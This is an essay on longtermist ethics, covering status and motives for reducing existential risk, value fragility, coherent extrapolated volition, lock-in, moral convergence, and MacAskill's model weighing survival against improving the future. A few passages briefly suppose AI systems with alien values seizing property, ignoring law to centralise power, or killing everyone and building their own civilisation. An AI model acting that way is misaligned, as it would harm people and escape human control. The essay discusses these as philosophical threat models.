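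Respect is easier to share. Two neighbours can come to respect each other more, and a town can regard all its nurses as good nurses without ranking them. Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues found that the link between income rank and well-being was about 80% smaller in the countries with the highest civic engagement, and more than three times as large in the most materialistic countries as in the least. They didn't show that civic engagement causes the difference, but if it does, low income rank needn't make people as unhappy as it often does now, and someone who wants to preserve the good side of status should care which kind of society survives.

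Rivalry can also benefit people other than the winner. Only one laboratory can be the first to cure a disease, but every patient benefits from the cure. Status has instrumental value here, and nothing would be lost if the researchers found the cure just as quickly out of curiosity. Sport may be different, because the contest is part of what people enjoy. The Economist reports that interest in chess has grown since the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Players evidently don't need to be the best in the world, or even better than a machine, to find it worth trying to win. Since losers can enjoy the game too, we have a reason to preserve competition apart from the status it gives winners.

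### Selfish motives for preventing a catastrophe

Someone who wants a long and enjoyable life has reason to hope that humanity survives. Someone who wants lasting fame needs humanity to survive long after her death, so that there are still people to admire her. But neither has much selfish reason to pay for safety. Suppose again that $100 billion would lower the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, and that every dollar helps equally. A donor who gives $100 lowers her own risk of death by one in a trillion. If she values her safety at the American government's figure of $11.8 million per statistical life, this is worth about a thousandth of a cent to her. If all eight billion people valued their safety as highly, her gift would be worth about $94,000 to them together, so the wish to stay alive can justify the spending even if it doesn't move any one person to contribute.

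Status and enjoyment can motivate people to help prevent extinction even when their work barely changes their own risk, because these rewards go to the people who do the work. Forethought notes that only someone who contributed gets the satisfaction of having helped. The same is true of admiration. A scientist who wants to be famous for stopping a pandemic may work on it every day for thirty years, far more than she would do for a tiny change in her own risk.

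An inventor's motive doesn't affect whether her work is worth doing. If a monitoring system halves the chance that an outbreak becomes a catastrophe, it does so whether she loves humanity or wants recognition. An altruist can also spend a lifetime on a system that never works.

People often confuse whether reducing existential risk is important with whether working on it suits a particular person. One essayist resolved at age twelve to save the world because clever people online said one should, and describes years of guilt and apathy as a result. The essay advises readers to stop treating other people's moral aims as obligations and to pursue what they really care about, which for the essayist is understanding the universe. A reader objected that if everyone in their community followed this advice, the world would probably end. Both could be right, since work can be important and still be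 unbearable for someone who hates it. The essayist's misery is evidence that guilt was a bad motive for this person, but it has no bearing on whether reducing the risk is important.

Other readers thought that people often don't have to choose between saving the world and enjoying themselves. One had become much happier after starting to work on the problem. Another was already planning a doctorate in economics and found that small changes would make it far more useful. A third pointed out that someone needn't be an altruist to want the world to continue, and that even Nietzsche or Ayn Rand might have tried to save it. A fourth advised people to go no more than 20% beyond what is comfortable, so that they could still be doing the work ten years later. That seems sensible, since someone who burns out after two years may achieve less than someone who works at half the pace for twenty.

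One reply went further and argued that communities should give people who do this work respect, friendship and emotional support in return. It is harder to say that virtue is its own reward when one is tired and alone than when one feels loved. Respect takes little effort to give, and giving it to one person doesn't take it from another. Forethought doubts that social approval could sustain public goods on a large scale, because it works best in communities of hundreds or thousands of people and may reward the wrong things. A single research field could be small enough, but approval could still be misdirected there. People notice a dramatic rescue more than a laboratory that never has a leak, so a scientist who wants admiration has a reason to neglect dull precautions.

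In most work, an employer can tolerate vanity by paying for results. That is difficult in work on existential risk, because humanity will probably survive the next ten years whether or not a particular project does any good, and funders can't tell from its survival who helped. They have to rely partly on what researchers tell them about their own work, so they have some reason to care about motives. They might ask an applicant how she would feel if a rival solved the problem first. If she mainly wants the catastrophe not to happen, she should be relieved.

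## Present wants, considered wants and flourishing

Status and enjoyment are things that people want now, and later people may want something else. If humanity should survive so that people can get what they want, we need to know which people and which wants. "Preserving what people want" can mean at least four things:

- satisfying present wants, so that people now alive get what they are after;
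- handing on present values, so that later people care about what people care about now;
- realising considered wants, so that the future is what people would choose if they knew more and had thought for longer;
- securing flourishing, so that lives go well whether or not anyone now wants lives of that kind.

### Two futures

In the first future, the people of the year 12,000 live extremely well, whichever account of well-being is right, but they want nothing that we want. They don't care for music, romance or sport, and they spend centuries on projects that nobody today could understand.

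In the second, a group of rulers in 1700 found a way to make their values permanent. Technology has improved since then, but kings still rule, some people still own others, and every school teaches that God wants it this way.

The table shows who should regard each future as a loss. The 1700 society needs two columns because what counts as a present want depends on the date.

| What matters | Thriving strangers | Values of 1700, judged today | Values of 1700, judged in 1700 |
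|---|---|---|---|
| Present wants | a loss if people now alive mind | a loss, since most people now alive would mind | no loss to those who wanted it |
| Present values | a loss | a loss | no loss |
| Considered wants | a loss only if we would still mind after reflection | a loss | probably a loss |
| Flourishing | no loss | a loss, at least for the enslaved | a loss, at least for the enslaved |

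The last column is a problem for anyone who wants to hand on present values. A slave trader in 1700 could also have wanted to hand on his values, and the permanent society would have preserved them. Someone who thinks he was wrong to want this, but that we would be right to, has to explain the difference. The natural answer is that our values are better. In that case, the reason to hand them on is that they are good, and we should be willing to replace any that turn out not to be.

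### How much of human value has to survive

Yudkowsky's essay *Value is Fragile* gives the best-known argument for passing on human values in detail. He claims that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless it is shaped by "detailed reliable inheritance from human morals and metamorals", metamorals being the standards by which people revise their morals.

Yudkowsky imagines minds that have nearly all human values but lack one. A mind without boredom might find the best possible experience and replay it forever. Another might want the feelings of discovery and love without caring whether it had discovered anything or loved anyone. A third might make real discoveries but have no consciousness, so nobody would enjoy them, though he isn't sure that such a mind is possible. He thinks there is more than one value whose absence alone would ruin the future, though he doesn't think this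 is true of every value.

Yudkowsky thinks that the human kind of boredom, which demands novelty for its own sake, is an accident of evolution, and that an intelligent being could lack it. Suppose a mind has a million years, can choose among a thousand experiences that each last a day, and only wants to have the best one as often as possible. It would be sensible for it to try them all, which would take under three years, and then repeat the best one for the rest of the time.

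Yudkowsky would still welcome a galaxy of beings who look nothing like us, enjoy things we can't imagine and pursue aims we couldn't understand. But he wants them to be conscious, to enjoy varied experiences, to learn and choose freely, and to care about something besides their own feelings. He would count the thriving strangers as a success if they had these deeper values, and would otherwise doubt that they were thriving.

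The argument is most convincing for a single mind that controls everything and pursues its goals without limit. Where many groups compete, one that never tried anything new might lose to neighbours that did. Competition could therefore keep exploration going even if nobody felt boredom, although it wouldn't guarantee that anybody enjoyed exploring.

### Descendants who differ from us

Hanson thinks that people who fear AI with strange values mostly fear the future itself. In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, he assumes that human cultures can vary enormously, that they have changed greatly over the last 100,000 years, roughly in step with technology and the economy, and that economic and technological change will probably become more than fifty times faster within a century or so. At fifty times the present pace, an eighty-year-old would have lived through four thousand years' worth of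 change. If all three assumptions are true, our descendants will soon have very different values even without AI.

*The Future of Values* points out that even if change continues no faster than it has for thousands of years, our distant descendants' values will be as strange to us as ours would be to our distant ancestors.

Hanson also counts AIs as descendants. In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, he says he means this literally, because the general theory of natural selection doesn't require descendants to share DNA. He argues that evolved creatures are wary of rivals but indulge their descendants, even when those descendants differ from them. In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), he calls for leaving our artificial descendants free to choose what they become.

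This treats descent as all or nothing. *Disentangling Our Terminal and Instrumental Values* argues that AIs might carry on a large or small part of our genes and culture, and that it is reasonable to care how much. Parents do care whose genes their children carry. But the essay also suggests that people overstate how many of their values are final, since they may want wealth or prestige largely for the power to get other things. We are more likely to succeed in passing down our values if we insist on fewer of them.

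Hanson gives another reason to worry less about values. In *Prefer Law to Values*, he argues that people should choose future robots as they would choose a foreign country to retire to. You would want friends there, low prices and protection from thieves, and you probably wouldn't consult a survey of the inhabitants' values. If robots use the same law to keep the peace with us and among themselves, humans could live comfortably on their investments, however odd the world the robots build. A commenter asked what would happen if the robots wanted to turn everything into paperclips, and added that the law would have to prevent anyone from centralising power. That seems right, because a law offers little protection against someone strong enough to ignore it.

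In *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith separates two fears that Hanson rejects. One is that AIs are more likely than future humans to murder people and seize their property. The other is that AIs are more likely to have values that would make the future worthless. A good law could remove the first danger without removing the second. For example, humans might live safely in one corner of a galaxy whose other inhabitants replayed a single experience forever. Ines would be content with that, but Tom would think nearly everything had been lost.

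Hanson doesn't welcome every change either. In a later interview, *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*, he warns that humanity has broken the process by which cultures evolve, and that this could end our civilisation.

He also claims that people would probably have voted against most past changes if they had foreseen them. If those changes were good on the whole, we should hesitate before blocking the next ones. But we learned our values from the history we are judging, so it is not surprising that we approve of where it led, just as historians in the permanent 1700 society would approve of where theirs led.

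### What people would want if they knew more

We could tell progress from mere change by asking what people would want if they understood their situation better. Philosophers use a similar idea to answer a classic objection to desire theories of well-being, which say that a life goes well when people get what they want. The objection is that these theories imply it is good for people to get things they want only by mistake. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) describes Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside, when it is actually in box B. Giving him box A would satisfy his desire for the box but do him no good.

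The usual reply is that only informed desires count, and an informed Fred would ask for box B. That reply doesn't cover every case. The philosopher John Rawls imagined an intelligent man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass. Rawls accepted that, on his own theory, counting grass is good for this man. Anyone who thinks the man is missing something must rely on an idea of flourishing that goes beyond what he wants.

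Yudkowsky proposes considered wants as a goal for a superintelligent AI. The AI would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished they were, and "had grown up farther together". These conditions would correct more than factual mistakes. Suppose Fred says he wants to kill Steve to protect other people, but his real motive is hatred. Fred also believes nobody should kill out of hatred, and he hopes to outgrow his own. If he did, the plan would horrify him. Yudkowsky concludes that helping Fred doesn't include helping him kill Steve.

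The further these predictions get from the actual person, the less we should trust them. Yudkowsky wouldn't believe a politician who claimed to know what Fred really wanted while Fred protested. He also suggests that distant predictions should be better grounds for preventing something than for doing it. Suppose our far-future selves would probably treasure cheesecake for reasons we can't understand. The AI might then stop people from destroying all the cheesecakes, but it shouldn't fill everyone's life with cheesecake.

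Yudkowsky isn't sure it would be wise to let someone look at the predicted future and veto it if it seemed terrible. American abolitionists in 1800 who saw the year 2000 would be glad that slavery had ended. But most would be disgusted by interracial marriage, and some might wonder whether abolition was a good idea if it led to that. Yudkowsky is certain that something about even a very good future would horrify us, so our horror would be weak evidence that anything had gone wrong.

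He tests his proposal by imagining al-Qaeda programmers who are building a superintelligence and sincerely want to avoid ruining the future. He would advise them to ask what wiser versions of everyone would want, rather than trust their present selves. He thinks they would give an atheist like him the same advice. By the same test, we would want the rulers of 1700 to have left room for second thoughts, so we should probably do the same.

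### Lock-in and drift

MacAskill fears lock-in for a similar reason. If one generation makes its values permanent, the mistakes in them become permanent too. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill list early lock-in among the main things that could keep a surviving humanity from a very good future. Later people might all want something better and be unable to bring it about.

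They also give reasons to think that serious mistakes remain. Many past victims of discrimination helped end it by protesting, striking and persuading others. Chickens can't do any of this, and people kill about 200 million of them a day. In future, people might design conscious computer programs that enjoy being servants and never complain, even if their servitude is bad. People who never exist can't object to their nonexistence. The methods that helped end some past wrongs may therefore fail to reveal these.

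But values can also get worse if nobody holds them fixed. Suppose each generation keeps 95% of the previous generation's values and approves of the small change. After fifty generations, only about 8% of the original values remain. The first generation might have welcomed changes that came from better arguments but rejected changes that came from fashion, however long it thought about them. Values could change much faster once people can alter their desires directly.

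Even preventing lock-in may require some permanent rules, such as a ban on any group taking power permanently. This ban would leave people far more choice than a rule about what everyone must value, but whoever wrote it could make a mistake that later generations would have to live with.

### Would reflection bring people to agree?

Acting on people's considered wants is much easier if those wants agree. Moorhouse and MacAskill think it is unlikely that, under good conditions, most people with power would come to understand what makes the future good and be motivated to pursue it.

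People already agree that health, wealth and freedom are good, but these things are useful for almost any purpose. Once everyone has plenty of them, people will turn to what they value for its own sake. A hedonist might eventually prefer a life of uniform bliss with hardly any desires. Someone who values satisfied desires would find that life nearly worthless.

Some present agreement also comes from pressure to conform. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the American government, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. Moral progress may have similar causes. If countries adopted liberal values because those values suit industrial economies, the trend might stop once human labour has no economic value.

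Moorhouse and MacAskill also point out that people have reflected very little on morality so far. They compare moral reflection to walking away from a shared starting point. Two people who set off in directions ten degrees apart will be less than two metres apart after ten metres, but about seventeen miles apart after a hundred miles.

Their main argument considers two possibilities about morality. The first is that some moral facts don't depend on anyone's attitudes. The truth might then be very far from what people want, and those who learned it might not care. If learning it would change what people cared about, they might prefer not to learn it, just as some avoid lectures about giving to charity.

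The second possibility is that what is right for each of us depends on our own attitudes after reflection. People would then find it easier to care about what is right, but they would have little reason to agree on it. Even two people who became classical utilitarians might disagree about which experiences are best and which kinds of brain or computer produce them most efficiently. If Yudkowsky is right that small differences in values can ruin a future, each might think the other's ideal future almost worthless.

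Better advice might not help, because people may not want to follow it. Someone buying a birthday present for their partner would probably still buy it even if they suspected that, after a million years of reflection, they would spend the money on strangers instead.

The best case for expecting more agreement starts from the premise that people are bad at moral philosophy. Bostrom has compared the greatest philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs, because they can barely do philosophy. Many moral disputes, including some about euthanasia, are really about what would happen if the law changed. If AI advisers reasoned much better than people do, they could settle many of these disputes and point out mistakes that people would then recognise.

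That would still leave disagreements about what is good in itself. But perhaps the arguments for the correct view are much stronger than those for other views, or anyone who has a good experience can see its value, so that people who tried the best experiences would come to believe in their value. In either case, AIs and aliens might come to agree with us too. Moorhouse and MacAskill find this more plausible than the common idea that humans will agree with each other but not with aliens or AIs. They think shared human preferences are too vague to pick out one ideal future from so many. Their point seems sound, but nobody has shown that anything else would lead people to agree, so we shouldn't count on agreement.

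Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that even for someone who expects no agreement, it makes sense to act as if broad agreement is possible rather than seek as much power as they can. They use some illustrative numbers. If nobody else will come to share your values, a hundredfold increase in your power might raise the value of the future from a hundred-millionth to a millionth of what it would be if you controlled everything. But suppose broad agreement is possible, humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, and survival would bring a tenth of the best possible value. You could gain just as much by raising the chance of survival by one in a hundred thousand. They think a person could raise it by more than that by devoting their life to the problem.

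### Trade and threats

People who never agree may still be able to give each other most of what they want. Suppose most people want a common-sense utopia, a future much like the present but without its worst faults and with plenty of what people now want, while a small minority wants the greatest possible total well-being. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority all the other reachable galaxies. Each group would get nearly everything it hoped for, even if it thought the other was largely wasting its share. Other groups could share the same resources. If one cares about bliss and another about wisdom, they could create a society of people who are both very happy and very wise.

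Moorhouse and MacAskill think trade is a more likely route to a very good future than general agreement. But trade works poorly when each group wants as much as possible of one very specific thing. Similar values can make it harder. Two people who each want everyone to worship their own god may have less to offer each other than either could offer an environmentalist. Groups also need something to trade. Some moral views may have nobody to bargain for them if a few people hold all the power, and a majority might ban what a minority values most.

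Threats could undo these gains. Suppose Bob cares deeply about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat huge numbers of them unless Bob gives her some of his resources. If he refuses, the animals may suffer, and if he gives in, she spends the resources on things he thinks worthless. Either way, he would prefer that she had never existed.

A few threats could do enormous damage if it is easier to create bad things than good ones. Suppose 99% of all resources go to good ends, and each percent produces one unit of value. The other 1% goes to carrying out threats and does a hundred units of harm. The total is 99 − 100 = −1, slightly worse than an empty universe. People with the best values may also be the least willing to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources to people who are more willing. Moorhouse and MacAskill think preventing threats is worth large sacrifices,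 but they aren't sure rival groups could agree on a stable legal system that did so.

### What to do now

Ines has the most reason to hurry, because the people whose wants she counts are dying. She should slow down only if they care enough about what comes after them. Someone who wants to hand on present values should be suspicious of any rapid change, especially technology that lets people alter their desires. People need time to protect considered wants. They should avoid irreversible decisions and keep power spread widely enough for minorities to argue and trade, even if some people now alive must wait longer for what they want.

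Tom needs research into well-being because he can't aim for flourishing without knowing what makes a life go well and which beings can have such a life. A future full of computer programs might be wonderful if the programs are conscious and can flourish, but it might contain no well-being if they feel nothing.

Suppose doctors could safely remove jealousy from every child before birth. Ines would ask whether parents now want this. Someone who wanted to pass on present values might refuse, because jealousy is part of how people now love each other. Someone who cared about considered wants might begin with a reversible treatment for adults, so that people could compare both ways of living before choosing for their children. Tom would ask whether lives without jealousy go better. If people without it were happier but less devoted to each other, he would have to decide how much devotion was worth.

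## Surviving against making the future good

Tom can help the distant future by lowering the chance that humanity loses its future altogether, or by trying to make that future better if humanity survives. Most people who share his concerns have worked on survival. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) argues that improving the future deserves roughly equal priority.

### S times F

MacAskill and Philip Trammell set out the model behind this claim in Forethought's *Supplement*. They define the value of the future as the difference that intelligent life from Earth makes to the universe. Extinction is worth 0, and the best feasible future is worth 100%. "Best feasible" means at the 99.99th percentile of how well things might go, so humanity would need to be extremely lucky to get it. The expected value of the future is then roughly S × F:

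- S is the probability that nothing this century locks humanity into a future worth almost nothing, meaning within 0.1 percentage points of zero.
- F is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids that.

A fuller version would include a third factor, the chance of surviving every later century. MacAskill and Trammell leave it out because they assume nobody can affect it now, so it would multiply the value of every option by the same amount.

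To illustrate the model, MacAskill supposes that S is 80% and F is 10%, which is close to what he believes. The future is then worth 8% in expectation. Removing all of this century's risk would raise that to 10%, a gain of two percentage points. Making every surviving future as good as the best feasible one would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much. Other inputs give very different ratios:

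| S | F | Gain from removing all risk (points) | Gain from perfecting the future (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 2 | 72 | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.25 | 90.25 | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.01 | 98.01 | 9,801 |
| 65% | 50% | 17.5 | 32.5 | 1.9 |
| 80% | 90% | 18 | 8 | 0.4 |

The first four rows use Forethought's figures. The last row is for someone who expects a surviving humanity to do very well, so more is at stake in survival. In general, there is more to gain from improving the future than from ensuring survival whenever S is larger than F.

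A commenter on MacAskill's launch post, *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* (2025), objected that he was far too optimistic about surviving advanced AI. But even if S were only 50% and F were 10%, perfecting the future would still gain nine times as much as removing all the risk.

But nobody can remove all the risk or perfect the future, so the ratios in the table exaggerate the difference between realistic projects. With S at 80% and F at 10%, raising F by one percentage point is worth eight times as much as raising S by one point, not 36 times. With S at 99% and F at 1%, it is worth 99 times as much, not 9,801. A point of F may also be much harder to gain than a point of S.

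### Why F might be low

In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a common-sense utopia with a hundred billion people alive at any time, all very happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. They argue that this future might still be worth only a small fraction of the best feasible one.

They define such fractions using gambles. If a common-sense utopia is worth less than half of the best feasible future, a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction is better than a certain common-sense utopia. They add that someone could believe this and still think it wrong to take the gamble on other people's behalf.

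Part of their case is historical. Most people since the invention of farming have lived in societies with slavery, the subjugation of women or savage punishments, and often even the victims didn't think these were wrong. On many moral views, a catastrophe is also happening now. Opponents of abortion point to more than 70 million abortions a year, people who give equal weight to foreigners point to the millions of children who die of preventable diseases, and defenders of animals point to factory farms. These people disagree about what has gone wrong, but each thinks that one flaw has made the world much less valuable.

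A common-sense utopia could have flaws of this kind without making its inhabitants unhappy:

- It might be too small. Humanity could in principle reach about 20 billion galaxies, and people who are content around one star may see no reason to fill them.
- It might treat conscious computer programs as property. If it gave them votes instead, they might soon outnumber humans and control everything, which would be a disaster if human values matter in particular.
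- It might divide up space badly. If whoever arrives first can keep a star, a few people could own nearly everything. Equal shares would give many stars to people who waste them. Some environmentalists would want to leave space alone, which to Tom would be an enormous waste.

For most of these choices, no option is safe on every reasonable view.

If any one flaw can ruin a future, its value may depend on multiplying the things that matter instead of adding them. Suppose six things matter and a society scores 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 on them. The average score is 0.78, but the product is 0.02. Similarly, chronic pain or severe depression can ruin a life that is otherwise going well.

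Moorhouse and MacAskill also imagine five independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The average product is about 0.03, while the best one in a thousand futures reaches 0.48 or more. The table compares this with two other assumptions about how the factors work:

| How the five factors work | Average future | Best one in a thousand | Average as a share of the best |
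|---|---|---|---|
| They multiply and vary independently | 0.03 | 0.48 | 7% |
| They multiply and always rise and fall together | 0.17 | almost 1 | 17% |
| We average them, and they vary independently | 0.50 | 0.87 | 58% |

If S is 80%, perfecting the future gains more than fifty times as much as removing all the risk under the first assumption, but only about three times as much under the last. The comparison therefore depends heavily on whether good things combine by multiplying. They probably do in some cases, since a galaxy full of machines that feel nothing contains no happiness, however large it is. But a happy society without much art would surely keep most of its value.

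The critical essay *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* points out that a product of positive numbers can't be negative, although a future full of suffering could be worse than nothing. This omission is serious because raising S does harm if F is negative, and MacAskill and Trammell assume that F is positive. The essay also suggests that with hundreds of factors, the average future might have 10⁻²⁰ of the value of a nearly perfect one, which would make survival almost irrelevant by comparison. That overstates the effect on F, because extra factors also lower the value of the best feasible future. With a hundred independent factors, the average is about 10⁻³⁰, but the 99.99th percentile is about 10⁻²⁹, so F is still roughly a tenth.

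The size of F also depends on why someone wants humanity to survive. For Ines, a common-sense utopia that began soon would achieve nearly everything, especially if its medicine kept people now alive in good health for centuries. Ruth would be nearly satisfied too, because humanity would be safe and thriving. Tom would regard it as a tragedy, because on the total view even an ideal society that filled the Milky Way would achieve only about one 20-billionth of what is possible.

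This means that if humanity became permanently confined to one happy solar system, Tom would have to value that future at well under 0.1% of the best feasible one. Oddly, the model would then count it as a failure of S, like extinction. Tom therefore can't simply take an S of 80% from people who estimate the chance of avoiding extinction or a hostile AI, because they don't count a small, pleasant future as a failure.

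### Is a common-sense utopia close to the best?

Suppose we could choose between a guaranteed common-sense utopia and a gamble with a 99.9% chance of painless extinction and a 0.1% chance of something even better. *Beyond Existential Risk* concedes that, according to common-sense intuitions, no future is good enough to justify that gamble. If so, a common-sense utopia has at least a thousandth of the value of any possible future. Many people would also refuse the gamble at far better odds, which suggests that a common-sense utopia has a large fraction of the value of the best future.

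The natural way to make sense of this is to suppose that value has an upper limit. For example, let a future that contains x times as much good as a common-sense utopia have a value of

x / (x + 1).

One common-sense utopia is then worth 50% of the limit, and nine are worth 90%. Expanding from nine to fill the reachable universe, with its roughly 10²² stars, would add at most another 10 percentage points. On this view F could easily be high, since nearly any large and happy future would come close to the limit.

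People's choices about their own lives give some support to this view. Forethought asks readers to compare ten years as good as the best experiences they have ever had with three days of the best possible experience followed by almost ten years of neutral existence. If the best possible experience were several thousand times better than the best they have known, the three days would be worth more than the ten years. Most people would presumably still choose the ten years, or at least hesitate, but they may be unable to imagine how good the three days would be. There is no reason to expect evolution to have given humans the greatest possible joy, and other kinds of minds might feel much more joy than we can.

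Other evidence suggests that the best experiences are far better than ordinary ones. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. In one survey, over half of respondents said that their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But perceived brightness, loudness and weight increase only with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, and pleasant feelings may too. These findings are compatible, because holding a newborn may be vastly better than eating ice cream even if holding twins is less than twice as good as holding one baby.

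A view with an upper limit on value may recommend the same things as Tom's if the limit applies to the whole universe. Suppose that alien civilisations already amount to a million common-sense utopias. Adding one more utopia would raise the total value by about 10⁻¹², and adding two would raise it by about twice that, because any short stretch of a smooth curve is nearly straight. To avoid this, the limit has to apply only to the difference that humanity makes.

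Suffering causes a bigger problem for the view that value has a limit. *Beyond Existential Risk* imagines a future in which huge numbers of beings around our sun live long lives of excruciating pain. Someone could use a technology that might end civilisation painlessly, but would otherwise make this hell ten times larger. If a hell ten times as large is ten times as bad, the technology is worth using only if its chance of ending civilisation is above 90%. If badness levelled off, a much smaller chance would justify using it. That seems wrong, because the extra victims would suffer just as much as the others. So even someone who believes that goodness has a limit will find it hard to believe that badness does.

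But if goodness has a limit and badness does not, even a tiny risk of disaster can determine whether survival is better than extinction. A future that used all 10²² star systems to create suffering might be 10²² times as bad as a common-sense utopia is good. In that case, a chance of such a future greater than one in 10²² would outweigh the near-certainty of a common-sense utopia, and humanity's extinction would be better than its survival. Defenders of common-sense utopia would be unlikely to welcome that conclusion.

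Another question is how to combine good and bad. Suppose that people settle all 10²² stars, and the civilisation's total suffering adds up to one star's worth. If we apply the formula to the good and the bad separately, the good is worth almost 100% and the bad is worth −50%. The total is about 50%, so one star's worth of suffering halves the value of an almost perfect civilisation.

If we subtract the bad from the good before applying the formula, the same civilisation is worth almost 100%, which seems much better. But if a million galaxies of suffering exactly balance a million galaxies of happiness, the total is zero, and adding a single common-sense utopia raises the future's value to 50%. It is hard to believe that one happy solar system could make such a difference to a future with so much suffering.

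Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that most plausible moral views are "fussy", meaning that on these views only a narrow range of futures is anywhere near the best. They show that it is hard to write a formula that makes common-sense utopia nearly ideal, which is weaker than showing that it isn't nearly ideal. Many people are surer that they would refuse the 99.9% risk of extinction than of any formula for comparing galaxies. But these people can't ignore the difficulty about suffering, since their view has to imply something about small chances of enormous harm.

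### Weighing several views at once

Tom might be unsure whether value has a limit. He could then give each view some weight and choose the option with the highest average value. Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate this with three views, each of which gets a third of the weight:

| | No limits | Limits on good and bad | Limit on good only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible future | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
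| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible future | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |

The average value of a common-sense utopia is about 0.53. A 54% chance of the best feasible future and a 46% chance of extinction would be just as good.

They also compare two plans. A cautious plan has a 90% chance of a common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of the best future and a 5% chance of extinction. An ambitious plan has a 70% chance of the best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of the worst future. Using the numbers in the table, the cautious plan is worth 0.53, and the ambitious plan is worth −333 because the worst future is so terrible on the third view.

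But the table sets the best future at 1 on every view, as though the same amount were at stake on all three. We could instead assume that suffering is equally bad on the views in the first and last columns. The worst future should then be −10,000 in both columns, so we have to multiply everything in the first column by 10,000. The cautious plan is now worth about 167 and the ambitious one about 1,667, so the recommendation reverses even though nobody's moral beliefs have changed. Moorhouse and MacAskill also use a third method, which makes the stakes equally large on each view in a statistical sense, and find that the cautious plan is slightly better.

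They argue against always setting the value of the best future at 1. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the universe we can affect is over a billion times larger than they had thought. Anyone using this method would have had to respond by giving the unlimited view less than a billionth of its previous influence. It would be strange for the view that gives the most weight to size to become irrelevant because the universe turned out to be big.

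The opposite danger is giving too much influence to the view on which the most value is at stake. Suppose the best use of resources is a thousand times better than a typical use on one view, a hundred thousand times better on another, and ten billion times better on a third. Unless our confidence in these views falls as quickly as the multiples grow, the most extravagant view will always dominate, and there is always a more extravagant one. *Beyond Existential Risk* treats this as a reason to distrust methods that let such views dominate. So uncertainty about value gives Tom some reason to care about F, but it doesn't determine how much risk he should accept for a better future.

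### Maxipok and the world government

In the model, following Bostrom's Maxipok rule means raising S and ignoring F whenever we act for the impartial good. This makes sense if all futures fall into two groups, one nearly worthless and the other very good, and nothing we do could produce a future in between. *Beyond Existential Risk* calls this claim Dichotomy. Bostrom wrote that the idea of existential risk is less useful if futures vary continuously in how good they are. But he also suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations would gradually approach the best possible course. That requires the kind of moral convergence Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt. A low upper limit on value would also support Dichotomy, but only if the problem about suffering has a solution.

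Someone who thinks value has no limit can defend Dichotomy in another way. Perhaps one arrangement of matter, which Forethought calls "valorium", produces thousands of times more value than nearly anything else. A future that makes as much of it as possible would then be superb, and other futures would be close to worthless.

This argument depends on which arrangements of matter people are likely to choose, so the claim that almost all possible arrangements are worthless doesn't support it. Almost none of them are cars either, but General Motors makes cars because it is trying to. Several groups may also divide up space between them. If a group with 30% of the galaxies makes valorium and the others make nothing of value, the future is worth 30% of the maximum. If that group had 31%, the future would be better by 1% of the maximum, although nobody would have prevented a catastrophe.

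To compare such changes with reductions in risk, *Beyond Existential Risk* divides the effect of an action into two parts. Let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and K the expected value of the future if we avoid it. The subscript x stands for the action, and b for a baseline in which we waste the same time or money. The gain in expected value is

(Pₓ − P_b) × K_b + Pₓ × (Kₓ − K_b).

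The first term is the survival part, and the second is the trajectory part, which comes from making surviving futures better or worse.

Now suppose that small terrorist groups could use engineered diseases to kill everyone, and that the risk of extinction this century is 1%. A strong world government would reduce the risk to zero. It would also reduce cultural diversity and permanently increase control over citizens, which would make the future 5% less valuable at every later time. Counting the surviving future without the government as 1:

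1. The survival part is (1.00 − 0.99) × 1 = 0.01.
2. The trajectory part is 1.00 × (0.95 − 1) = −0.05.
3. The total is −0.04, a net loss of 4% of the surviving future's value.

Under maxipok, the government should still be formed, because only the survival part counts. On these numbers, the government would be worth forming only if the risk it removed were above 5%.

The 5% figure is an assumption, and the example depends on the loss being permanent. If the government reformed itself after the first thousandth of humanity's future, the loss would be 0.005%, far less than the one percentage point of extra safety. Tom should therefore consider how hard the arrangement would be to undo before considering how unpleasant it would be.

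Ines and Ruth would judge the proposal differently. A 1% risk of extinction means 80 million expected deaths among people now alive. Ines would have to weigh those deaths against living under tighter control, but she would have little reason to count the loss of value in the distant future unless living people care about it. Ruth would probably support the government, but she would hesitate if she thought cultural diversity was part of what made humanity worth preserving.

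*Beyond Existential Risk* would replace Maxipok with the broader aim of avoiding harmful lock-in and improving any that does happen. It recommends work on "grand challenges", events where our decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. The world government would easily meet that threshold, whichever way the decision went.

### Would the effects last?

The view that every effect short of extinction eventually fades would not be enough to support Maxipok. A sceptic might hold this view because dictatorships fall and constitutions change, but *Beyond Existential Risk* points out that the sceptic should then try to prevent the end of civilisation rather than existential catastrophe in general. If AI killed everyone and built its own civilisation, a civilisation that began with humans would still exist. The sceptic would have no long-term reason to prevent that without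 giving up the claim that all other effects fade.

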